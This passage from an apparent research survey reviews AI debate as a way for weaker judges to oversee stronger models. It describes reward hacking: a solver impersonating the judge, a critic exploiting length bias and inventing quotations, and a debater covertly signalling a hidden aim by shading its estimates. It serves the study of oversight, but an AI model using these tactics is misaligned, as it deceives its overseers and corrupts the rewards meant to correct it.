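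Errors do less harm if someone can bound their frequency in advance. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who reviews one model's claim through a series of small checks and rejects it as soon as one fails. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, and a true claim passes 98% of the time because the person sometimes slips. After ten checks, the person accepts a false claim at most 0.1% of the time and a true one about 82% of the time. After 50 checks, the chance of accepting a true claim falls to 36%. The guarantee holds against any strategy the model might use, but someone has to justify the assumed pass rates for each task. The analysis also covers only whether to accept a claim, not what a model would learn from the decision.

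### What an optimisation oracle assumes

Two earlier papers on learning to debate are more encouraging, because they assume more. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Xinyi Chen, Angelica Chen and colleagues, 2023) and *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) model debate as a repeated two-player game with a fixed table of payoffs. The table gives the result for every pair of strategies and is far too large to write out, so the players access it through an optimisation oracle, a procedure that returns the best reply to given strategies. Each player can then efficiently learn to do almost as well, on average, as the best single strategy in hindsight. When both do this, their play, averaged over time, approaches an equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy.

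In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, the computation per round grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible actions. If an argument consists of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible arguments, but the base-2 logarithm is only about 1,329. The oracle makes this possible by finding the best of all 10⁴⁰⁰ arguments in a single call. It resembles Christiano's imaginary box that returns the highest-scoring string, and real debaters have no such oracle. A language model tries a few arguments, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the model would almost never produce the decisive argument, training may never reward that argument.

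As Lechner and colleagues point out, the debaters in these models also never have to learn the judge's rule, and the equilibrium answer is correct by assumption. So the two sets of results don't contradict each other. One treats the search for arguments as solved, and the other concerns how much the debaters can learn from each verdict. A practical training method needs both the search and the learning, even if the finished model answers without any search.

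### Human judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In 2024, a team led by Akbir Khan found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. Another team, led by Zachary Kenton, found weaker and more mixed effects when nothing was hidden from the judge.

More recent results with human judges are fairly good. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with similar gains for people who accepted the scientific consensus and people who doubted it. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% among those who accepted the consensus.

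Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for several experiments on unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not change accuracy significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When several judges combined their decisions by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

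These gains are real, but the judges still made many errors, and guessing would be right half the time. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The increase was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the judges understood the topic better.

The same study had mixed results with AI judges. Among judges not told to hold a particular prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. How well AI judges perform matters for training, because people can't judge the millions of debates that reinforcement learning may need.

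### When an AI judge benefits

Two conditions seem to decide whether debate helps an AI judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on the visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic could take either side, so neither model had to argue against its own assessment of the solution.

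Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The table gives the gain over consultancy in macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
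|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, debate helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. This matters in training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rounds of argument.

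Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and both conditions failed together in the unsuccessful pairs, so we can't tell which mattered more. In a later version of the work that adds mathematics, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge needs a minimum level of ability. This is a problem for overseeing much stronger systems, where the judge will be weakest relative to the debaters.

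### Search against a judge

A developer can also study debate by using search instead of training. The research group Arcadia Alignment did this in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each problem, the model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls. A weaker model judged the results, and the researchers calculated what would happen if each side kept only the best of several attempts.

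When the search picked the solutions that the judge liked best, the judge's approval rose but accuracy on programming problems fell. Picking the best of only ten or 20 candidates was enough to produce this harmful optimisation. Adding a critic reversed the effect, but also searching for the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference, which suggests that the critic's presence mattered more than its skill. However, the main test used only 28 problems, and the researchers think that a better critic might help once the search for solutions is more intense.

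Debate is not always a good use of computation. On formal proofs in Lean, adding a rebuttal round reduced accuracy, and giving the proposer more time to think worked better.

### Training by debate

Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first significant improvement. The debaters argued for assigned answers to multiple-choice questions, so the study did not show whether debate teaches a model to produce better answers of its own.

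The best evidence on whether debaters can learn to play well comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The same model played Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times and stayed fixed during training. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

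| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. More importantly, its accuracy held up as training continued, while accuracy under the judge alone declined. Without Bob, Alice learned to write comments that pretended to come from the judge or from an opponent. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and the judge's reviews had shrunk from 3,000 words to 500. Developers would not notice the decline on tasks without known answers, so they would not know when to stop training.

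Bob's behaviour is less reassuring, because in trials without a word limit his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also cite a similar experiment in which solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

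The original instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he got no reward for doing so and rarely did by late in training. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob based on the correct answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. A debater can identify the right answer and still fail to convince the judge, as in the problem of obfuscated arguments, though here the judge may just be hard to sway or inconsistent.

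Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. A single critique then helped less, but letting Alice answer it brought her accuracy almost back to its level in debates with the normal judge. This seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that extra rounds add little and that weak judges don't benefit, but they did not train their debaters, and they measured the accuracy of the judge, not of the solutions. The debaters still made some bad arguments to the weakened judge, with Bob often inventing quotations and Alice answering in capital letters.

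Debate also makes training slower. The researchers divided the learning rate by four for stability and used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems. Like MONA, debate is therefore worth using mainly on tasks without a reliable reward.

Newer protocols with better guarantees may be no easier to train. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models in prover-estimator debate on long texts with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

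### Critics who answer to another critic

Bob is rewarded for winning, so he benefits from making false objections whenever the judge believes them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a critic for being right. This critic, called a verifier, reads a mathematical proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended only on how close this score was to a human expert's. The verifier could therefore get the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws it listed.

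Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second critic, a meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws exist and justify the score. Leaving aside a check on the format, the verifier's reward became

R = (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

where s′ is the verifier's score, s is the expert's, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the criticism, from 0 to 1. If a proof deserves 0 and the verifier gives it 0 because of an imaginary error, the first factor is 1, but m is 0 and so is the reward. The average quality of the criticism, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. Since the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, some of the rise could reflect learning to please it.

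The verifier then rewarded a model for writing proofs. As the proofs improved and their errors became harder to find, the system collected many criticisms of each proof and used the meta-verifier to assess which were valid. In the last two rounds of training, labels produced this way entirely replaced labeling by human experts, and they agreed well with expert judgments in spot checks.

The finished system also searches. For the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs, collected 64 reviews of each, and revised the best proofs up to 16 times or until one passed all 64 reviews. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts graded the proofs, so these results don't come from proofs that only fooled the verifier. But Shao and colleagues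 did not run the same search without the meta-verifier, so we don't know how much the meta-verifier contributed to these scores.

This arrangement resembles debate, but the critic gains nothing by defeating the prover. It is closer to the cooperation that Lechner and colleagues suggest developers explore, and it shows that learned criticism can guide a powerful search. But it depends on experts who can score proofs for correctness, and developers would have no such scores to start from for a long-term plan.

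### Influence through true statements

Debaters who have learned to reach the right verdict honestly may still have some freedom in choosing which evidence to present. Suppose a hospital asks whether a new scheduling system would shorten waiting times, and the correct answer is "yes". Alice could win with evidence from any of 20 successful trials. If she picks the five in which a particular competitor's system did badly, all her statements are true and the verdict is right, but the judge may end up thinking poorly of the competitor. Bob has little reason to object, because he gains nothing from an objection that doesn't change the verdict.

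Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this problem by giving a debater two objectives:

U = Φ + λΨ

Here Φ measures success in the debate, Ψ measures some hidden aim, and λ is the weight the debater gives that aim. The debater considers only strategies that win often enough and picks the one that best serves both objectives. This is again harmful optimisation, but the debater is searching among honest, winning arguments, so a more accurate verdict does not remove it.

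Holland and colleagues work through an example using the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice estimates a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small errors. They measure how many bits of information the judge could get from the messages about a hidden hypothesis unrelated to the question. Alice can reveal the hypothesis by shading her estimates slightly up or down. The information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shading.

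For example, suppose each of a million steps is like a fair coin toss, and Alice shifts the probability of heads by 0.1 percentage points. The debate contains about 501,000 heads if she raises it and 499,000 if she lowers it. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 500, so the direction is usually clear from the whole transcript, although no single step looks suspicious.

The result measures how much information the judge receives, not whether a person would notice it or change their mind. A judge who reads only the one disputed step would receive much less information. Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also look for errors that lean the same way over many rounds, which makes this signalling harder but gives the judge more work. The check would not catch an Alice who chooses among true statements in some other way, such as the one who picks her five trials.
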